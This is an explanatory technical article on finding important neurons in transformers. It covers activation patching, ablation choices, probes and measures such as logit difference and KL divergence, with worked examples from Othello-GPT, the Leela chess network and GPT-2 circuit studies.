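# Finding the neurons that matter in a transformer: activation patching, statistical selection and their use on board-game models

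## Neurons, components and what it means for one to matter

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the moves of a game, and computes a score for each possible output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are some strong chess programs. Training sets a transformer's millions or billions of weights automatically, so no engineer decides what any one weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour, and how.

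Much of that work starts with a search, because even a small transformer has thousands of neurons and any one behaviour may depend on only a few of them. One way to search is activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Another is statistical selection, in which they record the neurons' activity over many labelled inputs and rank the neurons by how closely that activity follows the label. A neuron can rank first by one method and be missed by the other, because patching measures its effect on the output and statistical selection measures its correlation with the label.

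### One pass through a transformer

The input arrives as tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word; in a model of a board game it may be a move or a square. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat as the channel through which all the layers communicate. There is one such vector at every token position. Each layer adds to it twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. With x for the stream at one position, and eight heads in the layer, the update that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write down comes to this:

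x′ = x + A₁(x) + A₂(x) + … + A₈(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can attend to, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. In most language models, a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. A neuron is one entry of that longer list, after the nonlinear function. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and uᵢ for its output vector, the column of the second matrix that belongs to it. Leaving aside a constant term,

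MLP(x′) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, while its activation changes from input to input, so the neuron can only add more or less of that one vector to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each possible output. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, any linear function of it splits into contributions from embeddings, heads and neurons, and several of the methods below depend on this. A component is any part of the model on which a researcher can intervene, from a whole layer down to one neuron, or the stream at one position.

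### The neuron as a unit

Neurons are not obviously the right things to look at. We can describe a vector in infinitely many coordinate systems, and its entries in the usual one need not mean anything. This worry is justified for the residual stream. If we rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before.

The same trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The function that the network computes therefore depends on the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis, and typically reserves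 "neuron" for its directions.

The contrast with the stream is less clear in practice than in theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that single coordinates of the stream carry special significance in trained models. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. The choice of where to look in the MLP still matters, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, meaning subsets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output, which comes after the second matrix.

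A privileged axis need not have a single meaning, however. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular, since rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the point that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. A network with enough dimensions for all its features might still represent them along directions that do not line up with its neurons.

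Doubts of this kind led many researchers to replace neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of rarely active features. Arora and colleagues question whether that was necessary. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, they needed only about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form when all the other neurons were held at their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were. The sentences came from simple templates, and the result does not show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning, but it does show that neurons can be useful for studying and changing a behaviour even if they don't.

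### Othello-GPT and Leela

Claims about neurons are hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the properties the model ought to represent. They are much easier to check in a model trained on a board game.

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. It begins with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All enemy discs caught this way change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

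In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on this game without building in any of the rules. Its input is a list of moves, with one token per move. The vocabulary has 60 squares because the four central ones are occupied from the start. In their notation the letter gives the row, so C4 is directly below B4. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the model to predict the next move at every point. Because the moves are random, there is no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

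On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization does not explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

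Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 million parameters and 2,048 neurons per layer, or 16,384 in all. The board never appears in the input, so the model needs some substitute for it to predict legal moves. The colour of a disc depends on every capture since a player placed it.

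Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations under the network's guidance. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network alone picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela's developers trained this version to reproduce the results of searches that an earlier model ran.

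Leela is also a transformer, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and every attention head can attend to all of them. It has 15 layers, 109 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 heads and 1,024 neurons, which is few neurons for a stream of that width. The network computes a logit for moving from each square to every other square, and a fixed final step rules out illegal moves. Leela is given the current position, which Othello-GPT has to work out, so the interesting question is how it chooses a good move. Leela also rescales the residual stream itself during the forward pass, so the sum described above no longer holds exactly, and some techniques that rely on it are harder to apply.

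These models are useful because a short program can replay any game and label exactly what stands on every square, which discs the last move flipped and which moves are legal. A researcher who suspects a neuron of detecting some pattern can check it against thousands of positions with no labelling errors. The rules of chess settle which moves are legal but not which move is best, so Jenner and colleagues used Lichess puzzles, which have a single winning move and come annotated with the best line of play. The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the concern that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, has room to memorise many special cases, and may not resemble a typical language model, which would limit how far the lessons carry over.

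### Four claims behind the word "important"

A researcher who calls a neuron important may mean any of four things, and one of them can be true while the others are false.

The weakest claim is that the neuron's activity correlates with a property of the input. To test it, researchers run the model on many labelled positions and score how well the neuron detects the property. A good score does not establish why they correlate. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, for example, describes "clock" neurons, whose activity depends more on the move number than on which moves the players made. Corner moves are almost never legal early in a game and more often legal towards the end, so a clock neuron would detect legal corner moves better than chance even if it carried no information about the discs near that corner.

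A neuron may also write towards an answer, meaning that the vector it adds to the stream raises that answer's logit. Direct logit attribution measures this by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output vector with the answer's row of the unembedding matrix. Apart from a final rescaling, the result is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit. A correlation between the neuron's activation and the answer doesn't determine the sign of this contribution. For example, the last layer of Othello-GPT contains neurons that are active when a particular move is legal but lower that move's logit, and removing them makes the move more probable. The researchers hypothesize that this happens because the model is trained to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves.

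An early neuron can have a direct attribution score close to zero and still be vital if it influences the output through later layers.

Claiming that a behaviour fails without a component, or that the component can restore it, requires intervening on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) separates these two claims using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The clean run contains the phrase, and the corrupted run contains random words in its place.

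Noising patches values from the corrupted run into the clean one to test which components are necessary. Here, noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Denoising patches clean values into the corrupted run to test which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean activation already reflects both words. Restoring the head's output leaves "Peace" missing, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. A component that passes the denoising test may therefore depend on earlier components that fail it.

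Redundancy reverses this. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover it, but removing one changes nothing, so someone who ran only the noising test would discard both. Heimersheim and Nanda point to cases in language models where backup heads take over after researchers disable the usual ones. The backup heads usually make up for only part of the lost effect, about 0.7 of it in one study they cite, so removing the original component still tends to have a measurable effect.

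Ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or with its average, also gives evidence of necessity, but looser evidence. It removes everything the component carries, including information unrelated to the behaviour being studied, and a zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text by human preference, makes a similar distinction. It associates noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, but describes zero ablation only as measuring the effect of removing a component.

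### Information that is present and information that the model uses

The gap between correlation and cause also affects the most common tool for reading a model's internal state, the linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay as they are. For one square of an Othello board with three possible states, the linear version is

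p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the residual stream at some layer and W is a matrix with one learned direction for each state. If the probe predicts the square accurately on new games, then the stream contains information about that square in a form that a linear function can extract. A probe with a nonlinear layer of its own can recover more, but it is then harder to tell how much of the work the probe is doing.

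A probe's raw accuracy can mislead unless it is compared with the accuracy of probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square of an Othello board black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 20 to 23% of the time on the trained model and 27 to 29% of the time on an untrained one. Probes can get this far on an untrained network because even random weights preserve some trace of the moves. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time, so using that as the baseline would overstate what the model had learned. A poor result also doesn't prove that the information is absent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes on the same model reached over 99% accuracy in its later layers.

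Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. To test whether the model uses it, Nanda and colleagues edited the stream along the probe's directions so that it encoded a slightly different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. A neuron that tracks a property well needs the same kind of test, because later layers may not use its output either. The edit shows that later layers depend on those directions in the stream, but it does not identify the neurons that wrote to them.

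## Choosing the two inputs, the replacement value and the measure

A claim like "Othello-GPT plays legal moves" is too vague to test by patching. Researchers must first choose two inputs on which the model behaves differently, a value to replace a component's activation, and a measure of how much the output changes. Changing any of these choices can change which components look important.

### A pair of inputs tests only what differs between them

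Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of inputs with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations carry several pieces of information, including the language of the sentence, the landmark and the fact that a location comes next. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it locates the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the components that store the language. Patching doesn't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts. For example, a patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only establishes that the answer is a country, even if the model could not answer without it.

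Much of the evidence on this point comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt such a sentence, and patching with each one locates something different.

| Change to the sentence | Names, in order | What the pair can locate |
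|---|---|---|
| None (the clean sentence) | John, Mary, John | |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model stores the names themselves |
| The other person becomes the giver | John, Mary, Mary | The identity and position of the right answer |
| A third person becomes the giver | John, Mary, Alice | Whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| New names and no repetition | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components involved |

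Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. They compared their results with the circuit of attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found for IOI in that model. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver, patching picked out five helpful heads, only one of which was a name mover, a head that copies the answer to the output. The known circuit has three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause, patching picked out all three and no other helpful heads, so the two experiments had only one helpful head in common.

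With multiple-choice questions, a pair of prompts can easily test something narrower than intended. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses school science questions with four lettered answers and makes each corrupted prompt by reordering the answers, which changes the correct letter but not the question or the correct answer. Such a pair can locate components that connect an answer to its letter, but it cannot isolate the ones that recall the science. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) addresses this with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the correct symbol and one that swaps the correct content.

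Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate components, say the corrupted input largely defines the task, so they use the same set of corrupted inputs for every method they compare. They also want a model to perform well on both the original and the corrupted inputs. GPT-2 small got 6% of their simplest multiple-choice questions right and none of their additions, so contrasting two addition prompts in that model would reveal little about how a model does arithmetic.

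For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow pairs, which help identify what each component tracks. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they need inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### A pair from the Othello opening

In Othello, we can work out exactly what a pair of inputs tests. This example uses standard Othello notation, where columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from the top. Li and colleagues used letters for rows instead. White starts on d4 and e5, and Black on e4 and d5.

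Suppose Black opens with d3. The new disc and the one on d5 enclose the disc on d4, which turns black, so White has only the disc on e5. White can reply at c3 (enclosing d4), c5 (enclosing d5) or e3 (enclosing e4). The same reasoning gives White's replies to Black's other three openings.

| Black's opening | White's remaining disc | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | e5 | c3, c5, e3 |
| c4 | e5 | c3, c5, e3 |
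| e6 | d4 | d6, f4, f6 |
| f5 | d4 | d6, f4, f6 |

The openings d3 and e6 make a good pair because no reply is legal after both. With 1.d3 as the clean input, 1.e6 as the corrupted one, and ℓ for the logit that the model gives a move, we can define the measure as

M = (ℓ(c3) + ℓ(c5) + ℓ(e3)) / 3 − (ℓ(d6) + ℓ(f4) + ℓ(f6)) / 3

A model that has learned the rules should give a clearly positive M after 1.d3 and a clearly negative M after 1.e6. If we patch an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, the share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

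(M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

The rescaled score is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the whole contrast. Zhang and Nanda rescaled their logit differences in the same way. They also compared sets of answers: given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", they added up the logits of all two-digit endings above 45 and subtracted those of all endings below 45.

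The openings d3 and c4 do not work as a pair of inputs. Both allow the same replies, so M_clean and M_corrupted should be nearly equal, and the formula would divide by a number close to zero. The boards still differ, because d3 is occupied in one game and c4 in the other. To find where the model records that difference, a researcher would need another measure, such as the output of a linear probe for one of those squares. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest internal measures of this kind when the final output is not specific enough.

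The d3 and e6 games are also both one move long with White to play, so a "clock" neuron that mostly follows the move number will have much the same value in each run, and patching it will do almost nothing. This is useful if the aim is to find neurons that respond to the board.

The pair has a serious weakness, because Othello has only four possible one-move games and the model could have memorized the replies to each without working out the board. Pairs from later in the game avoid this but are harder to make, because changing an early move can make a later one illegal and produce a list of moves unlike anything in the training data. Replacing only the last move with another legal one avoids that problem. The measure then compares the replies legal only in the clean game with those legal only in the corrupted game, and leaves out any legal in both.

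Every Othello move is a single token, so two games of equal length always line up position by position. Language researchers have to choose prompts that match in length. For their experiments on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts, with the same number of tokens in both prompts of each pair.

### What to put in a component's place

A matched input provides both the contrast and the replacement value, which is the value the component had on that input. Mueller and colleagues give the usual argument for this choice, that the component only receives values it actually takes on some input. Without a matched input, researchers have to get the value elsewhere, and the *reward-lens* documentation recommends zero ablation in that case.

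Zero is easy to use, but Li and Subramani call it an arbitrary value. The mean activation over a dataset is somewhat easier to defend. A third choice is a random resample, the component's value on another input drawn at random. Researchers can also corrupt the whole run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, then patch clean values back in. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

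Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes the information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts other information that may be wrong or may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. For example, if a neuron in Othello-GPT detects that e3 is a legal reply, replacing its activation with one from another game deletes its information about e3, but may also make later layers treat e3 as legal when it isn't.

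To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least harm. Writing M(x) for the full model's output and M(x; a) for its output when the component has the fixed value a, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the inputs x of the task

where L measures how far the two outputs are apart. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower average loss. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average loss over several constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one.

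They compared the methods on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, ablating each attention head and each MLP block in turn. The matched inputs were the same sentences with random, distinct names. The table's middle column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched inputs.

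| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the optimised constant. By Li and Janson's argument, all of the excess is spoofing, so most of the damage from zeroing was unrelated to the information the component carried. The optimised constant also gave the ranking closest to the one from matched inputs, which is helpful for tasks where nobody can construct a good pair.

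The method requires training the constant by gradient descent for each component and each task, and the result depends on the inputs. If every input in the dataset were the game 1.d3, the best constant would be the component's own value on that game, so the loss would not rise and even an indispensable component would look unimportant. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might convey something to the later layers.

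Other comparisons have found no single best replacement value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced randomly chosen units inside the attention layers of four models. With half of the units replaced, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 49.7% of the time under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, against 60.1% with nothing replaced. Their proposed method, replacing each unit with its most common value, gave 51.3%. Resampling from random or machine-generated text gave between 18% and 27%. In the vision model they tested, the differences between zero, mean and most common value were within the noise. In RoBERTa, an older language model, zero did best of the three when they replaced 90% of the units. The resampled values did not come from sentences of the same task, so the low resampling scores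 show how harmful an unrelated input can be and are not evidence against matched inputs.

The choice of replacement value sometimes barely affects the conclusions. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on whole heads and MLP blocks with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and their findings held.

Patching from a matched input and ablating can also disagree because they measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified one-block model in which the ablation acts on the weights. Patching changes the output in proportion to the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, whereas ablation changes it in proportion to the component's value on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Suppose a score is the sum of two components' contributions, each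 −0.5, and the model changes its answer when the score rises above zero. Ablating one component leaves a score of −0.5, so the answer stays the same. If each component would contribute +1 on the matched input, patching either one raises the score to +0.5 and the answer changes. Someone who only ablated would conclude that neither component mattered.

### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda ran the most direct test of how the choice of corrupted run affects the results. For each task they corrupted the same tokens in two ways, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings and by swapping in similar tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They patched clean activations into each corrupted run and counted an attention head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table gives their results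 for logit difference. The pattern was similar for probability in factual recall and arithmetic.

| Task and model | Parts patched | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, GPT-2 XL | Several MLP layers at a time | No clear peak | Peak near layer 16, 2 to 5 times as high |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 5 helpful heads, 2 harmful | The same 7, plus one more helpful head |
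| Completing a later year, GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 5 helpful heads | 5 helpful heads, 3 of them the same, and 3 harmful |
| Addition and subtraction, GPT-J | Single MLP layers | Peak up to 4 times as sharp | Flatter |
| Multiplication, GPT-J | Single MLP layers | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that language models look up facts in their early-middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the factual recall peak that supported this claim largely disappeared. In addition and subtraction, however, noise gave a weaker peak than token replacement.

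In the year-completion task, earlier and more elaborate searches had also found four of the five heads that token replacement detected. Adding noise did not reveal one of those four, head 11 in layer 8 (counting from zero), under any measure that Zhang and Nanda tried.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal working, and they found some evidence for this on IOI. On clean sentences the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After token replacement they behaved the same way with the two names swapped. After noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). After noise it brought back only about half (0.49), so the noise had also damaged something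 that restoring those heads could not repair.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, and noise only where tokens do not align or no similar token exists. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they only patched clean values into corrupted runs. Researchers must also choose the strength of the noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

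Li and Janson later compared noise with their own method, which replaces the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, patching layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no window restored more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise blurred the result here but produced the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. The two results do not conflict, because Li and Janson patched attention layers and Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers, but they make it hard to predict which way noise will distort a new experiment.

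### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

The same patch can look large or small depending on the measure. Researchers commonly use the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, the probability of the right answer, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P is the clean run's distribution, Q is the distribution being compared with it, and the sum runs over every possible output y.

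Logit difference suits transformers because their components add their outputs to the residual stream, so one component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the others do. Its effect on an answer's probability depends on the probability the model already assigns to that answer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Logit difference also ignores components that raise both answers equally. In IOI, a head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "John".

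The measure can also make a patch that breaks the model look like a success. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong replies, so any damage that flattens its output moves M towards its clean value. Suppose M is 8 after 1.d3 and −8 after 1.e6. A patch that leaves all six replies with equal logits gives M = 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour, although the model no longer distinguishes legal replies from illegal ones. Because M uses averages, a patch that raises the logit of c3 by 3 and lowers that of c5 by 3 leaves it unchanged. M also ignores the other 54 moves in the vocabulary, so a patch could make an illegal corner move the model's top prediction without changing M. Checking the individual logits reveals all three problems.

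Probability works worst for finding components that push against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, two "negative name mover" heads lower the logit of the correct name in IOI. Under token replacement, the probability of that name in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's test required a drop of about 0.027 and missed one of the two heads, which produced a drop of 0.022. Logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability in the corrupted run was only 0.0005, and the test on probability detected neither head.

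The same thing would happen with the Othello pair. After 1.e6 the moves c3, c5 and e3 are illegal, and a good model gives them almost no probability. Patching in a neuron that lowers their logits could hardly reduce that probability further. This matters in practice because some last-layer neurons in Othello-GPT do lower the logits of legal moves.

Measuring probability instead of logit difference can also change which tokens seem more important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at every token of the prompt and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at its middle tokens. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured logit difference.

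KL divergence covers the whole output, so it is attractive for Othello-GPT, which has to spread probability over all the legal moves. It would detect the illegal corner move that M does not detect. It also picks up changes unrelated to the question, such as a head that boosts all names. Any departure from the clean run increases it, so it does not distinguish a patched model that has become better at the task from one that has become worse.

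Measures that record only whether the top answer is right are the least suitable for exploration. Many components usually contribute a little each, and such a measure attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when they disagree.

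Components that push against the right answer also make whole circuits harder to score. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may look complete because it matches or exceeds the full model's performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Both are based on faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its value from a matched input, and both combine results over many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards high faithfulness, including values above 1, so it favours helpful components. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from 1, including when a circuit outperforms the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does,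 including unwanted behaviour.

CMD still penalizes methods that correctly identify harmful components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that such a method gives these components large scores and therefore puts them in the circuit. Faithfulness then drops and CMD gets worse.

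## Running the patch, from whole layers down to single neurons

Once researchers have chosen the inputs, the replacement value and the measure, they repeat the same short patching loop for each component. Interpreting the results is harder, and testing every neuron takes a very large number of runs.

### Where the method comes from

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, part of the drug's effect on the disease may come through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, treating a value inside the model as the intermediate variable.

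Researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt the ratio was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passed through one internal value, they kept the word "nurse" but set the value to what it had been with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect. They then changed the word while holding the value fixed, which measures the direct effect, the part that bypasses that value. They could measure both effects because a model can be run on the same prompt under any combination of conditions, whereas in a medical trial nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

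*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used the operation to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. The model, a version of the early transformer BERT, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. A simple algorithm can solve this by working out how the two words are related and reversing the answer if it finds a "not". If BERT stores the relation between the words in some vector, copying that vector from one example into another should flip the answer exactly when the two relations differ.

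Geiger and colleagues called this copying an interchange intervention. They ran about 7 million interventions at one location, one for each pair of their 2,678 examples. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap had the predicted result. They calculated that random effects would almost never produce a group larger than 20. However, the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples, so the evidence covers only part of the task.

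Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then ran the loop across every layer and token position of GPT-2 XL and called it causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda later re-examined this noise-based experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda treat all these methods as variants of activation patching. They advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for any denoising experiment and others only for the version with Gaussian noise.

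### The procedure

A denoising experiment on one pair of inputs has five steps.

1. Run the model on the clean input, save its activations and record the measure, M_clean.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record M_corrupted.
3. Run the corrupted input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component at the chosen position, replace its activation with the saved clean one. Let all later layers compute as usual.
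4. Record the measure again, as M_patched.
5. Undo the replacement and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component or position.

In a noising experiment, the researcher instead saves activations from the corrupted run and copies them into the clean run. In both cases the researcher directly changes only the patched component, but any later component that takes its output as input can change too.

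The normalised effect, the rescaled score from the Othello example, is the change the patch makes divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean input, −1.0 on the corrupted input and 2.0 after the patch, the effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the gap. The score can fall below 0 or above 1. In this example, a patch that raises the logit difference to 3.8 scores 1.2, and one that lowers it to −1.4 scores −0.1. For noising, the matching score is the share of the gap that the patch removes, (M_clean − M_patched) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

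Researchers usually repeat the experiment over many pairs, and the result depends on how they average. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which copies components between two versions of the same model, divides the change for each input by that input's gap and then averages. This gives a lot of weight to inputs with a small gap. Suppose a patch moves the measure by 3 on a pair with a gap of 4, and by −0.2 on a pair with a gap of 0.1. The scores are 0.75 and −2, which average to −0.625. Dividing the sum of the changes by the sum of the gaps gives 2.8 / 4.1, or 0.68. Discarding pairs with a small gap avoids the problem.

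Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, average each component's effect over all the pairs and then take the absolute value of the average. A neuron that raises the measure on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half therefore scores zero. They also note that a neuron with a large effect on a single prompt, such as one that responds to one particular name, will have a low average. Looking at the effects on individual pairs reveals both kinds.

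### Two toy circuits

Denoising and noising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. Suppose neurons A and B are both active on the clean input and inactive on the corrupted one. A later neuron, C, takes input from both, and only C affects the output directly. In the AND circuit, C is active only if both A and B are. In the OR circuit, C is active if at least one of them is. C equals 1 when active and 0 when inactive, and the measure is M = 4C − 1, which is 3 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted one.

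| Circuit | Patched | M after denoising | Share restored | M after noising | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A alone, or B alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| AND | A and B together | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| AND | C | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | A alone, or B alone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| OR | A and B together | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
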